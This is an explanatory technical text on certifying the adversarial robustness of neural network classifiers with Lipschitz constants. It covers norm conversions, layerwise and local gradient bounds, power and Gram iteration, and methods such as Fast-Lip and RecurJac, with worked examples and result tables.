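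Suppose we know an L_2 constant K_2 and want an L_infinity radius. It is best to convert only the input norm, which gives a radius of margin / (sqrt(2) × sqrt(d) × K_2). If we also switch the output norm to L_infinity, the constant stays the same, but the factor of sqrt(2) in the denominator rises to 2, so the radius shrinks by a factor of 1.41. Switching the output norm to L_1 instead lowers that factor to 1 but multiplies the constant by the square root of the number of classes, so the radius shrinks by a factor of 2.24 for ten classes and 22.4 for 1,000.

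In the example network, the L_2 certificate with one constant for the logit vector gave a radius of 1 at (2, 1). Dividing it by sqrt(2) gives an L_infinity radius of 0.707, which is larger than the 0.5 obtained by using L_infinity for both inputs and outputs. A constant computed directly for L_infinity inputs and L_1 outputs would be 2 and give the true distance of 1. Certificates with one constant for each margin don't depend on the choice of output norm, since a margin is a single number and all L_p norms of a single number are equal.

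### Mixed operator norms

The factor sqrt(d) accounts for the L_infinity perturbation with the largest L_2 norm, even if the network ignores it. The factor can be smaller for a network that ignores some directions of its input. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) consider classifiers of the form f(Px), where the matrix P projects the input onto a subspace and f is a network. The mixed operator norm of P, from L_infinity to L_2, is the largest L_2 norm that Px can have if every entry of x lies between -1 and 1. An L_infinity perturbation of size e changes the input of f by at most e times this norm, measured in L_2, so we can divide the L_2 radius certified for f by the mixed norm instead of sqrt(d).

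For a projection onto a subspace of dimension k, the mixed norm lies between sqrt(k) and sqrt(d). It equals the largest L_1 norm of any L_2 unit vector in the subspace, so it is small if every direction in the subspace is sparse. This agrees with the earlier formula for the loss, because the gradient of f(Px) always lies in the subspace and its L_1 norm is therefore at most the mixed norm times its L_2 norm.

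Computing the mixed norm is NP-hard. The length of Px is convex in x, so it is largest at a corner of the cube of allowed inputs, which has 2^d corners in d dimensions. A certificate needs an upper bound on the global maximum, so finding a local maximum isn't enough.

Awasthi and colleagues compute such a bound with adjustable weights. They take positive weights a_1 to a_d that add up to d, and divide row i and column i of P by sqrt(a_i). If m is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, then for every allowed x, the squared length of Px is at most m × (a_1 x_1² + ... + a_d x_d²), which is at most m × d. Equal weights give m = 1 and the usual factor sqrt(d). The algorithm then repeatedly increases the weights of the coordinates in which the current worst direction goes beyond the cube. Every choice of weights gives a valid bound, so the result is still valid if the algorithm stops early.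 The best bound on the squared norm is at most pi/2 times the true value, so the bound on the norm is at most about 1.25 times the true value.

The group projected each colour channel of CIFAR-10 onto 200 dimensions, which kept most of the information in the images. The bound on the mixed norm was 30.22, compared with 55.42 for sqrt(d), so the same L_2 radius gave an L_infinity radius 1.83 times larger. However, the L_infinity limit applies to the coefficients of the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, rather than to the pixels.

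### Combining an L_1 and an L_infinity certificate

Two certificates at the same input can imply more than either does alone. Suppose a classifier's prediction is constant within both an L_1 ball of radius e_1 and an L_infinity ball of radius e_inf, where e_1 lies between e_inf and d × e_inf, so that neither ball contains the other. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) ask what L_p radius these certificates guarantee for p between 1 and infinity.

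The naive answer converts each certificate separately and keeps the larger result:

max(e_inf, e_1 / d^(1-1/p)).

This ignores the fact that an adversarial example has to lie outside both balls. Its largest entry must be at least e_inf, and its entries must add up to at least e_1 in absolute value. The perturbation with the smallest L_p norm that meets both conditions has one entry of e_inf and spreads the remaining e_1 - e_inf evenly over the other d - 1 entries. The exact radius for the union of the two balls is therefore

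(e_inf^p + (e_1 - e_inf)^p / (d-1)^(p-1))^(1/p).

In high dimensions this is barely an improvement, because spreading the remainder over thousands of entries adds little to the norm.

The third bound uses the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both. With a for the fractional part of e_1/e_inf and q for the dual exponent of p, the largest L_p ball inside the hull has the radius

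e_1 / (e_1/e_inf - a + a^q)^(1/q).

The dimension d has disappeared. If e_1/e_inf is a whole number, the L_2 radius is simply sqrt(e_1 × e_inf).

The formula follows from the gradient of a linear classifier with a margin of 1. The L_1 certificate means that no entry of the gradient exceeds 1/e_1 in absolute value, and the L_infinity certificate means that the absolute values of the entries add up to at most 1/e_inf. The L_q norm is largest when as many entries as possible have the maximum size. The limit on the sum allows e_1/e_inf such entries, rounded down, plus one smaller entry of a/e_1. Dividing the margin by the L_q norm of this gradient gives the formula. The gradient is zero for any remaining inputs, so their number doesn't affect the result.

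The table compares the three bounds on the L_2 radius for a small example and for radii that Croce and Hein used on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10.

| Setting | Naive bound | Union | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2, e_1 = 1.5, e_inf = 1 | 1.061 | 1.118 | 1.342 |
| MNIST: d = 784, e_1 = 1, e_inf = 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| CIFAR-10: d = 3,072, e_1 = 2, e_inf = 2/255 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.125 |

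The hull gives an L_2 radius up to about 3.8 times the one from the union for d = 784, and up to about 5.3 times for d = 3,072. The gain is largest when e_1 is close to sqrt(d) × e_inf.

The hull bound requires the classifier to be affine on the region, meaning linear apart from an added constant. The decision boundary is then flat, so if both balls lie on one side of it, their hull does too. A curved or bent boundary can enter the hull without entering either ball. In the two-dimensional example, the perturbation (1.1, 0.7) has an L_1 norm of 1.8 and an L_infinity norm of 1.1, which puts it inside the hull but outside both balls, so an adversarial example there would contradict neither certificate. Croce and Hein therefore apply the bound within a single linear piece of a ReLU network. They measure the distance in each norm from the input to the nearest point where a unit switches or two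 logits become equal, and use these distances as e_1 and e_inf.

If both radii come from global Lipschitz constants of the margins, the network need not be affine. On every linear piece, no entry of the gradient exceeds K_1 and the entries add up to at most K_infinity in absolute value. The sum of their q-th powers is then at most K_infinity × K_1^(q-1), and taking the q-th root gives

K_p ≤ K_1^(1/p) × K_infinity^(1-1/p).

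The resulting radius, e_1^(1/p) × e_inf^(1-1/p), equals the hull bound if e_1/e_inf is a whole number and is somewhat smaller otherwise. In the example network, K_1 = 1 and K_infinity = 2 give K_2 ≤ sqrt(2), and this bound is exact.

### Exponents below 1

For p between 0 and 1, the L_p formula still measures size, but it isn't a true norm because it violates the triangle inequality. Limiting the size of a perturbation under this formula favours attacks that change a few inputs a lot. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓ_p Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes this limit as a softer version of limiting the number of changed pixels.

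For p < 1, an L_1 certificate also holds at the same radius in L_p, because the L_p distance is never smaller than the L_1 distance, but this radius can be far from the best possible. Levine and Feizi build classifiers that are Lipschitz with respect to the sum of |x_i - x'_i|^p without the final root, which satisfies the triangle inequality, unlike the L_p distance itself. Raising the certified radius to the power 1/p gives the L_p radius. For p = 1/2, a radius of 3 in the sum becomes an L_p radius of 9. Their certificates are deterministic for ordinary image files and clearly better than those converted from L_1.

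### Certifying several norms at once

Training a network for one norm usually leaves it without useful guarantees in the others. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, trained one CIFAR-10 network for L_2 and another for L_infinity, then ran a verifier on both. The L_2 network had a certified robust accuracy of 56.5% at an L_2 radius of 0.5 and 0% at an L_infinity radius of 8/255. The L_infinity network had 36.3% at the same L_infinity radius and only 6.0% at the same L_2 radius. Neither certificate could replace the other because, under the conversion rules, an L_2 radius of 0.5 becomes 2.3/255 in L_infinity, and an L_infinity radius of 8/255 becomes 0.031 in L_2.

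Croce and Hein addressed this by adding a penalty to the training objective. The penalty pushes the decision boundary and the borders of the linear piece around each training image further from that image in both L_1 and L_infinity. By the hull bound, this also improves robustness for every exponent in between. They then used existing verifiers to certify each test image in L_1, L_2 and L_infinity together. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2, 0.1 and 2/255, the network was certifiably correct on 35.4% of the images, against at most 2% for networks trained by earlier methods. On MNIST, with radii of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, it was certifiably correct on 79.2%. The training raised the ordinary error rate on CIFAR-10 to 47%, compared with 23% for a network trained without regard to robustness.

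Jiang and colleagues call CURE the first deterministic framework for this task, although Croce and Hein's work is also deterministic and five years older. One version of CURE trains on whichever of the L_2 and L_infinity perturbations gives the worse loss. Another fine-tunes a network already trained for L_infinity, with an extra term that keeps the certified margins for the two norms similar. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network reached 29.3% certified accuracy for L_1, L_2 and L_infinity together, with radii of 1, 0.5 and 8/255, compared with 3.5% for the L_infinity network and 0% for the L_2 network. Fine-tuning reduced ordinary accuracy from 51.8% to 40.2%.

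A method that handles several norms doesn't necessarily certify robustness in all of them at once. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) improves randomized smoothing by using different amounts of noise for different inputs, and tests the method against L_1 and L_infinity perturbations separately. Laplace noise gave the best results in L_1 and Gaussian noise in L_infinity, so a user who needs both guarantees from one smoothed classifier would have to accept a weaker result in at least one norm.

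## Bounding the constant layer by layer

The certificates so far assume that a valid Lipschitz constant is available. The simplest way to get one for a deep network is to bound each layer separately and multiply the results. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first did this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they computed an L_2 bound for every layer of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. The calculation needs only the network's weights, so it works on very large networks.

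### The composition rule

Suppose f has the constant K_f, g has the constant K_g, and the network computes g(f(x)). For any two inputs x and x',

distance from g(f(x)) to g(f(x')) ≤ K_g × (distance from f(x) to f(x')) ≤ K_g × K_f × (distance from x to x').

So K_g × K_f is a valid constant for the composition, as long as we measure the output of f and the input of g in the same norm. Applying this rule once per layer shows that the product of all the layers' constants is a Lipschitz constant of the network. This is the layer product bound. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) proves a local version, in which each layer's constant only has to hold for the values that can reach that layer. The paper describes the global version as simple but very conservative.

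Networks that branch need two more rules, which Luo and colleagues prove. The sum f + g has the constant K_f + K_g. If a network concatenates the outputs of f and g, the constant is (K_f^p + K_g^p)^(1/p) for finite p, and the larger of K_f and K_g for L_infinity.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, combine these rules in an algorithm called AutoLip, which handles any function that a program computes in a sequence of simple steps. At each step, AutoLip multiplies the constant already found for each input by the step's largest slope with respect to that input, then adds the results. On a plain chain of layers, this gives the layer product.

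### Linear layers

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a constant vector. The constant vector cancels when we subtract one output from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Three cases have a simple description:

- In L_infinity it is the largest row sum of absolute weights. Each output's own constant is the sum of the absolute weights in its row, and the output with the largest sum sets the norm.
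- In L_1 it is the largest column sum. Moving one input by e changes the outputs by e times that input's column sum in total, and the worst perturbation again moves only one input.
- In L_2 it is the largest singular value, also called the spectral norm. The matrix turns a ball of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and the largest singular value is the length of its longest half-axis.

For other values of p, computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard in general. An upper bound is easy, however. If C is the largest column sum and R the largest row sum, then

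operator norm in L_p ≤ C^(1/p) × R^(1-1/p).

To prove this, we write each absolute weight |w| as |w|^(1-1/p) × |w|^(1/p) and apply Hölder's inequality to each output. For an input change v, the p-th power of the change in output i is at most R^(p-1) times the sum over j of |w_ij| × |v_j|^p. When we add these bounds over all outputs, the weights |w_ij| multiplying each |v_j|^p sum to at most C, so the p-th power of the norm of the output change is at most R^(p-1) × C times the p-th power of the norm of v. Taking the p-th root gives the result.

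For p = 2 the bound is sqrt(C × R), which can be much larger than the spectral norm. For example, a 1,024 by 1,024 orthogonal matrix whose entries are all 1/32 or -1/32 has a spectral norm of 1, but its absolute row and column sums are all 32, so the bound is 32.

The layer product also lets us bound each margin separately with little extra computation. The margin over class j is a linear function of the last hidden layer, and its weights are the difference between two rows of the output matrix. The margin's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the L_q norm of that difference times the product for the earlier layers, which we compute only once for all margins.

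### Activations, pooling, residual connections and normalisation

ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so its constant is 1 for every p, as Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) note in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. Smoother activations can have smaller constants. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, is exactly 1/4, though Scaman and Virmaux list it as 1. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, but in a network with four sigmoid layers it makes the product 256 times larger than necessary.

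A max-pooling layer divides an image into windows and keeps the largest value in each. If the windows don't overlap, its Lipschitz constant is 1 for every p. If one input can belong to m windows, it can be the largest value in all of them, so raising it can change m outputs by the same amount, and the constant is m^(1/p). Scaman and Virmaux use 1 for all max-pooling, as do Khromov and Singh (2023) in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. In L_2, this is too small when windows overlap. Average pooling is linear, and over separate windows of n values its constant is n^(-1/p), so averaging 2 by 2 blocks halves the product of the layers' L_2 constants.

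A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, giving x + g(x). The sum rule bounds its constant by 1 + K_g, which covers the case where the two terms change in the same direction. If g(x) = -x/2, they change in opposite directions and the true constant is 0.5, but the rule gives 1.5.

Batch normalisation rescales each feature by a factor that is fixed after training, and the layer's constant is the largest absolute factor. It is better to merge the layer with the linear layer before it than to bound the two separately. If the linear layer multiplies two features by 10 and 1, and normalisation multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, the separate constants are 10 and 1, which give a bound of 10. Together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the merged layer's constant is 1.

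| Part of the network | L_1 | L_2 | L_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | largest column sum | largest singular value | largest row sum |
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-pooling, separate windows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-pooling, up to m windows per input | m | sqrt(m) | 1 |
| Average pooling, separate windows of n values | 1/n | 1/sqrt(n) | 1 |
| Residual connection x + g(x) | at most 1 + K_1 of g | at most 1 + K_2 of g | at most 1 + K_infinity of g |
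| Batch normalisation after training | largest factor | largest factor | largest factor |
| Convolution, moving one pixel at a time | largest kernel sum out of an input channel | largest singular value over all frequencies | largest kernel sum into an output channel |
| Dot-product attention | none | none | none |

### Convolutions

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. It is a linear layer, but writing out its matrix is rarely practical. If the input and output each have 64 channels of 224 by 224 pixels, the matrix has about 10^13 entries, nearly all zero.

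The L_1 and L_infinity norms come directly from the kernel, because every position uses the same weights. For L_2, the Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, and a convolution acts on each frequency separately. As Brau and colleagues explain, each frequency has its own small matrix, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The transform doesn't change L_2 lengths, so the spectral norm of the convolution is the largest singular value among all these matrices.

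This formula is exact if the image wraps around at its edges. Most networks surround the image with zeros instead, and the formula can then give too small a value. For example, suppose a kernel subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour in a row of three pixels. The spectral norm is 1.732 with wrap-around but 1.802 with zeros at the edge. Adding the zeros to the image before applying the formula gives a valid upper bound. In this example, one extra zero makes a row of four pixels, and the formula gives 2.

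### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process their input as a list of vectors called tokens. In an attention layer, each output is a weighted average of all the tokens. The layer scores each pair of tokens using their dot product, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Because each score is a product of two parts of the input, the effect of changing one token can grow with the size of the others.

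Three tokens with one number each are enough to show this. Let the tokens be 0, t and -t, and let the weight that token i gives to token j be proportional to exp(x_i × x_j). The first token gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. If we increase the first token slightly, weight moves from -t to t, and the output rises at a rate of

(2t² + 1) / 3.

This rate is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. Since t can be as large as we like, no finite constant is valid for all inputs. A local constant still exists on any bounded set of inputs, though it may be very large.

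One replacement multiplies two tokens by the same matrix, then scores them by the negative squared distance between the results. This makes the layer Lipschitz, but Brau and colleagues point out that the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. LipsFormer, a redesigned transformer, uses a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two tokens and not on their lengths. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides each token by its own standard deviation and so greatly amplifies small changes when a token's entries are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

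### Computing the spectral norm

Row and column sums take one pass through the weights, but the spectral norm of a large matrix requires an iterative approximation. The standard method is power iteration, which starts with any vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. The length of Wv is the estimate of the norm.

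Scaman and Virmaux show how to do this without writing out the matrix W. The product of the transpose of W with Wv is the gradient, with respect to v, of half the squared length of Wv. Deep learning software computes such gradients automatically, for convolutions as well as ordinary linear layers.

The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), for example, has singular values 3 and 1. If we start from v = (1, 0), then Wv = (2, 1), and its length of 2.236 is our first estimate of the largest singular value. One round of power iteration turns v into a multiple of (5, 4) and raises the estimate to 2.984. A second round gives a multiple of (41, 40) and an estimate of 2.9998.

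These estimates approach 3 from below and never exceed it, because 3 is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Stopping early is therefore unsafe. Using the first estimate, 2.236, would make the certified radius 34% too large. Small errors also compound across layers, so underestimating each of ten layers by 1% makes the radius about 10% too large. Starting from v = (1, -1) is even worse, because the estimate for this matrix then stays at 1 forever in exact arithmetic.

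Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest singular value. For W it is sqrt(10) = 3.162. Multiplying the transpose of W by W tightens the bound because it squares every singular value, so the largest one accounts for more of the Frobenius norm. The product has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) and a Frobenius norm of 9.055, whose square root is 3.009. Squaring the product gives rows (41, 40) and (40, 41) and a Frobenius norm of 81.006, whose fourth root is 3.00006.

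| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.00006 |

Gram iteration in effect computes the L_2, L_4 and L_8 norms of the list of singular values, and so on, approaching the L_infinity norm, which is the largest singular value. It converges most slowly when all the singular values are equal. Even then, with 1,000 of them, the bound after ten rounds is within 0.4% of the true norm.

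A layer product computed by power iteration is, strictly speaking, only an estimate of an upper bound. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, considers iteration from above the most appropriate for sound certification. This computation must also keep its own rounding errors from pushing the result below the true norm.

### Why the product is loose

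The layer product assumes that one perturbation is the worst case for every layer at once, which is false for the example network. The first layer's matrix has rows (1, 0), (-1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, -1). The second layer adds the four hidden units, so the first logit and the margin both have weights (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Norm | First layer | Second layer | Layer product | True constant | Certified radius at (2, 1) | True distance |
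|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| L_2 | sqrt(2) | 2 | 2 sqrt(2) | sqrt(2) | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| L_infinity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The product is twice the true constant in all three norms, so each certified radius is half of what it could be.

Following a perturbation through the network shows why the L_2 bound is loose by a factor of 2. At (2, 1), the worst perturbation of length 1 is (0.707, 0.707). The first layer maps it to (0.707, -0.707, 0.707, -0.707), which has length 1.414, the most that the layer's constant allows. But the second and fourth hidden units are off, so ReLU blocks their changes and leaves (0.707, 0, 0.707, 0), which has length 1. The second layer doubles the length only of vectors that point along (1, 1, 1, 1). This vector is 45 degrees away from that direction, so the logit changes by 1.414 instead of 2. The blocked units and the misalignment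 each reduce the change by a factor of sqrt(2), which gives the total factor of 2.

The same two effects occur in larger networks. Scaman and Virmaux point out that the L_2 product is exact only if the activations map the direction of each layer's largest output to the direction the next layer amplifies most. ReLU can only keep an entry or set it to zero, so it can align the two directions only to a limited extent.

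They calculate how much the product overestimates the constant if both directions are random. The dot product is largest when ReLU keeps only the entries where the two directions have the same sign, which is about half of them. In a layer with n units, an entry of a random unit vector has an average absolute value of about sqrt(2/(pi × n)), so each kept entry contributes about 2/(pi × n) to the dot product, and the n/2 entries together contribute about 1/pi. If every layer stretches one direction far more than all others, each activation layer therefore makes the product too large by a factor of about pi. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers, so its product is about 100 times too large. In a trained network, the directions aren't independent and several may be stretched almost equally, so this calculation indicates the rough size of the error but doesn't predict it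 for a particular network.

The product also depends on how the weights are scaled between layers. In the example network, if we multiply the weight going into the first hidden unit by 10 and divide the weight coming out of it by 10, the network computes the same function, but the L_2 product rises from 2.83 to 17.4.

Choosing better weights doesn't always make the bound tight. The function |x|, the building block of the example network, has a true constant of 1. Two ReLU units can compute it with an L_infinity product of 2, and Huster and colleagues prove that no ReLU network computing |x| has a smaller L_infinity product, however many layers it uses. A tighter bound requires analyzing several layers together or accounting for which units can switch near the input.

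### Measured looseness on ordinary networks

Nobody can compute the true constant of a large network, but the largest gradient norm over a sample of inputs is a lower bound on it, which limits how loose the product can be. For a network with several outputs, the spectral norm of the matrix of all their gradients replaces the gradient norm. If the product is only slightly larger than the lower bound, both must be close to the true constant.

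Khromov and Singh first tried this on a small classifier with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on 45 points from three classes. The layer product was 389. The largest value at the training points was 136, and a dense search of one million points raised it to 144. The true constant is therefore at least 144, so the product was at most 2.7 times too large.

The gap is much wider for large image classifiers. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares layerwise bounds with the largest ratio of output change to input change found in a sample. For AlexNet, the bound was 2,510 and the largest measured ratio was 0.00732, a factor of about 340,000. For the deeper GoogleNet, the bound was 9.67 × 10^12 and the largest ratio was 0.0484, a factor of 2 × 10^14.

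Part of this gap comes from the lower bound, because ratios between pairs of sampled inputs tend to miss the steepest places. For one small network, Khromov and Singh computed a lower bound of 8.8 from pairs and 19.4 from gradients. But even a much better lower bound would leave a gap of many orders of magnitude for GoogleNet.

Khromov and Singh used gradients at 200,000 ImageNet images to compute a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of ResNet50, a 50-layer network with residual connections. The layer product was up to about 40 orders of magnitude larger than this lower bound. Even before training, the product was around 10^27. Dividing any realistic margin by such a number gives a certified radius of practically zero.

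The sampled images might have missed the steep parts of the function. To test this, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the largest gradients in a smaller network, ResNet18, and averaged them in pairs. The gradients at these points were less than twice as large. This suggests that the product is the main source of the gap, at least for inputs similar to the data. The function could still be much steeper elsewhere, and a global constant has to cover those regions too.

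The gap between the product and the lower bound grows with depth. Khromov and Singh trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on a small classification task. From two hidden layers upwards, the product grew roughly as the 3.3rd power of the number of hidden layers, and the lower bound roughly as the square. Doubling the depth multiplied the product by about 10 and the lower bound by about 4. However, five depths are too few to distinguish a power law from exponential growth. Khromov and Singh attribute the very large product for ResNet50 to exponential growth with depth.

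Ordinary training makes the network more sensitive. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training and the product 66-fold. In ResNet50, training also made the product looser. The trends that Khromov and Singh fitted to the last 30 of 90 training epochs imply that the product grew about 19-fold over that period, while the lower bound rose by about 22%.

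Width affects the bounds differently from depth. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour images, both the product and the lower bound rose with width until the network had about as many weights as there were training images, then fell as width increased further.

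## Bounding the gradient only near the input

The layer product is the same at every input, but a certificate only needs a Lipschitz constant that holds on one ball around the input. On a small ball, many ReLU units never switch between on and off. Units that stay off contribute nothing to the gradient, so a bound that excludes them can be much smaller.

### Which units can switch

Take a unit in the first hidden layer with weights w and added constant b. Over an L_p ball of radius R around x, the weighted sum that enters its ReLU ranges over

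w·x + b ± R × (L_q norm of w).

Throughout the ball, the unit is on if the lower end is at least 0 and off if the upper end is at most 0. Otherwise, it is undecided.

At (2, 1), the sums entering the four units of the example network are 2, -2, 1 and -1, and each unit's weights have an L_2 norm of 1. For any L_2 radius below 1, relu(x1) and relu(x2) therefore stay on and the other two units stay off. The margin's gradient is (1, 1) throughout the ball, so the local constant is sqrt(2), half the layer product. Dividing the margin of 2 by this constant gives 1.414, but we have established the constant only for distances below 1. The certificate is min(1, 1.414) = 1, compared with 0.707 from the layer product.

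In deeper layers, the sums depend on earlier ReLUs. The cheapest approach passes an interval for each unit forward through the network. A tighter method, Fast-Lin, encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. If its input z lies between l and u, then

u × z / (u - l) ≤ relu(z) ≤ u × (z - l) / (u - l).

Combining these lines gives every unit in the next layer an upper and a lower bound that are linear in the network's input. The formula for the first layer then gives the range of these bounds on the ball. Loose ranges can make a fixed unit look undecided but never make an undecided unit look fixed, so they reduce precision without affecting soundness.

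### Gradients at the kinks

The ball may contain points where the input to some ReLU is exactly 0 and the gradient doesn't exist. The Clarke Jacobian extends the gradient to such points. A Jacobian is a matrix with one row of slopes for each output, so for a single output it is the gradient. To construct the Clarke Jacobian at a point, we take every limit of gradients along sequences of differentiable points approaching that point, then include all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at 0, the limits are 0 and 1, so the Clarke Jacobian is the interval from 0 to 1. Luo and colleagues note that the construction works for any locally Lipschitz function, because such a function is differentiable almost everywhere.

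Including these extra slopes doesn't change the Lipschitz constant. By the triangle inequality, a weighted average of gradients can't have a larger norm than the largest of them, and the norm of a limit of gradients can't exceed the upper limit of the gradient norms nearby. The largest norm in the Clarke Jacobian over an open region therefore equals the local Lipschitz constant, and any upper bound on it is also a valid Lipschitz constant.

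In practice, algorithms build the Jacobian with the chain rule, multiplying the weight matrices and giving each undecided unit a slope between 0 and 1. This treats the slopes as independent, so it may include Jacobians that the network never has. For the earlier function 2x - relu(x) + relu(-x), whose true slope is always 1, the chain rule at 0 allows every slope from 0 to 2, which gives a valid but loose upper bound of 2. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses this chain rule approach and shows that only the slopes 0 and 1 need checking. The norm is convex in each slope, so intermediate values can't give a larger maximum.

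### Bounding each entry of the gradient

With hundreds of undecided units, there are too many combinations of slopes to try. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, avoid this by bounding each entry of the gradient separately. Their algorithm, Fast-Lip, takes the network's weights, an input, a norm, a radius R, the predicted class and one competing class. It works as follows:

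1. Subtract the competing class's output weights from those of the predicted class, so that the network computes the margin.
2. Run Fast-Lin to find out which units are on, off or undecided.
3. For one hidden layer, the slope of the margin with respect to an input is a sum over units. Each unit that is on contributes the weight into it times the weight out of it. An undecided unit contributes either this product or nothing. Adding only the positive products of the undecided units gives the largest possible slope, and adding only the negative ones gives the smallest.
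4. For more layers, repeat the calculation with the ranges found so far in place of fixed weights.
5. For each input, keep the larger absolute value of the two ends. The L_q norm of the resulting list is an upper bound on the local constant K_p.

The last step can combine worst cases that never occur together. For example, the function max(x1, x2) equals relu(x1 - x2) + relu(x2) - relu(-x2). Near the point (1, 1), its gradient is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so its L_2 constant is 1. Fast-Lip computes a maximum of 1 for each entry, so it returns the norm of (1, 1), which is sqrt(2).

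Fast-Lip works on fully connected ReLU networks under any L_p norm. Each layer takes about as much computation as the matrix multiplications in an ordinary evaluation of the network. Weng's group tested it on 100 images per network, with a randomly chosen competing class for each image, using a single processor core. The table gives the average certified radius and the average size of the perturbations that attacks found, which is an upper bound on the true distance.

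| Network | Norm | Layer product | Fast-Lip | Attack | Time for Fast-Lip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | L_infinity | 0.00263 | 0.02512 | 0.129 | 0.2 s |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | L_2 | 0.402 | 0.590 | 1.88 | 0.2 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | L_infinity | 0.00001 | 0.00264 | 0.130 | 3.1 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | L_2 | 0.177 | 0.065 | 1.89 | 2.7 s |
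| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 units | L_infinity | 0.00000 | 0.00008 | 0.022 | 29 s |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 units | L_2 | 0.00029 | 0.00407 | 0.97 | 27 s |

In L_infinity, Fast-Lip improves greatly on the layer product, but its radii shrink quickly with depth. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the last layers of a deep network, where most units are likely to be undecided. They also write that Fast-Lip outperforms the layer product, but their L_2 results include two exceptions, the four-layer network in the table and a six-layer CIFAR network. This is probably because Fast-Lip adds up the sizes of many separate products, while the spectral norm accounts for how they cancel. Both bounds are valid, so a user can compute both and keep the smaller constant.

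Fast-Lin can also certify robustness on its own by applying its linear bounds to the margin. Fast-Lip has to run Fast-Lin first, but it gave a larger radius than Fast-Lin only for L_1 perturbations of two-layer networks.

### Using known signs to merge layers

*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) reduces the loss of precision in deeper networks. It works back from the output, computing lower and upper bounds on every entry of the Jacobian. The contribution of an undecided unit in the middle of the network to an entry is the product of three factors: the slope of the output with respect to the unit, the unit's own slope, and a weight. Fast-Lip uses the worst value of the first factor for each unit separately, although these values may occur at different inputs.

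RecurJac first checks the sign of that factor. Suppose the output rises with the unit's value everywhere in the ball, and the weight is positive. The contribution is then largest when the unit's own slope is 1 and smallest when it is 0, whatever the exact size of the first factor. RecurJac can therefore fix the unit's slope and merge the weights on either side of it into one matrix. This leaves the same kind of problem for a network with one fewer layer, which RecurJac handles by calling itself. It uses intervals, as Fast-Lip does, only for units where the sign is unknown.

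For L_infinity perturbations, a similar step tightens the bound on the gradient's L_1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Where the signs of the entries are known, RecurJac bounds their signed sum as a single quantity. This avoids assuming that every entry reaches its maximum at the same input.

RecurJac covers all L_p norms and any activation whose slope lies between 0 and a constant, including sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU. It handles max-pooling by rewriting each maximum with ReLUs. It needs at most as much computation as Fast-Lip multiplied by the number of layers. On a ten-layer CIFAR network with up to 2,048 units per layer, computing one Lipschitz constant took 10.5 seconds on a single core. Two variants that work forwards from the input sometimes gave slightly tighter bounds, but took one hour and five hours.

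On small balls, RecurJac's constants were up to two orders of magnitude smaller than those from Fast-Lip. As the ball grows, more units become undecided, and the constant levels off at a value valid for all inputs. Even this global value was orders of magnitude below the layer product. The certified radii improved less. For ordinary MNIST networks with three and four layers, RecurJac certified average L_infinity radii of 0.0226 and 0.0210 against the runner-up class, compared with 0.0180 and 0.0160 for Fast-Lip. For a four-layer network trained on adversarial examples, the radius rose from 0.042 with Fast-Lip to 0.074 with RecurJac.

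### Sloped bounds on the backward pass

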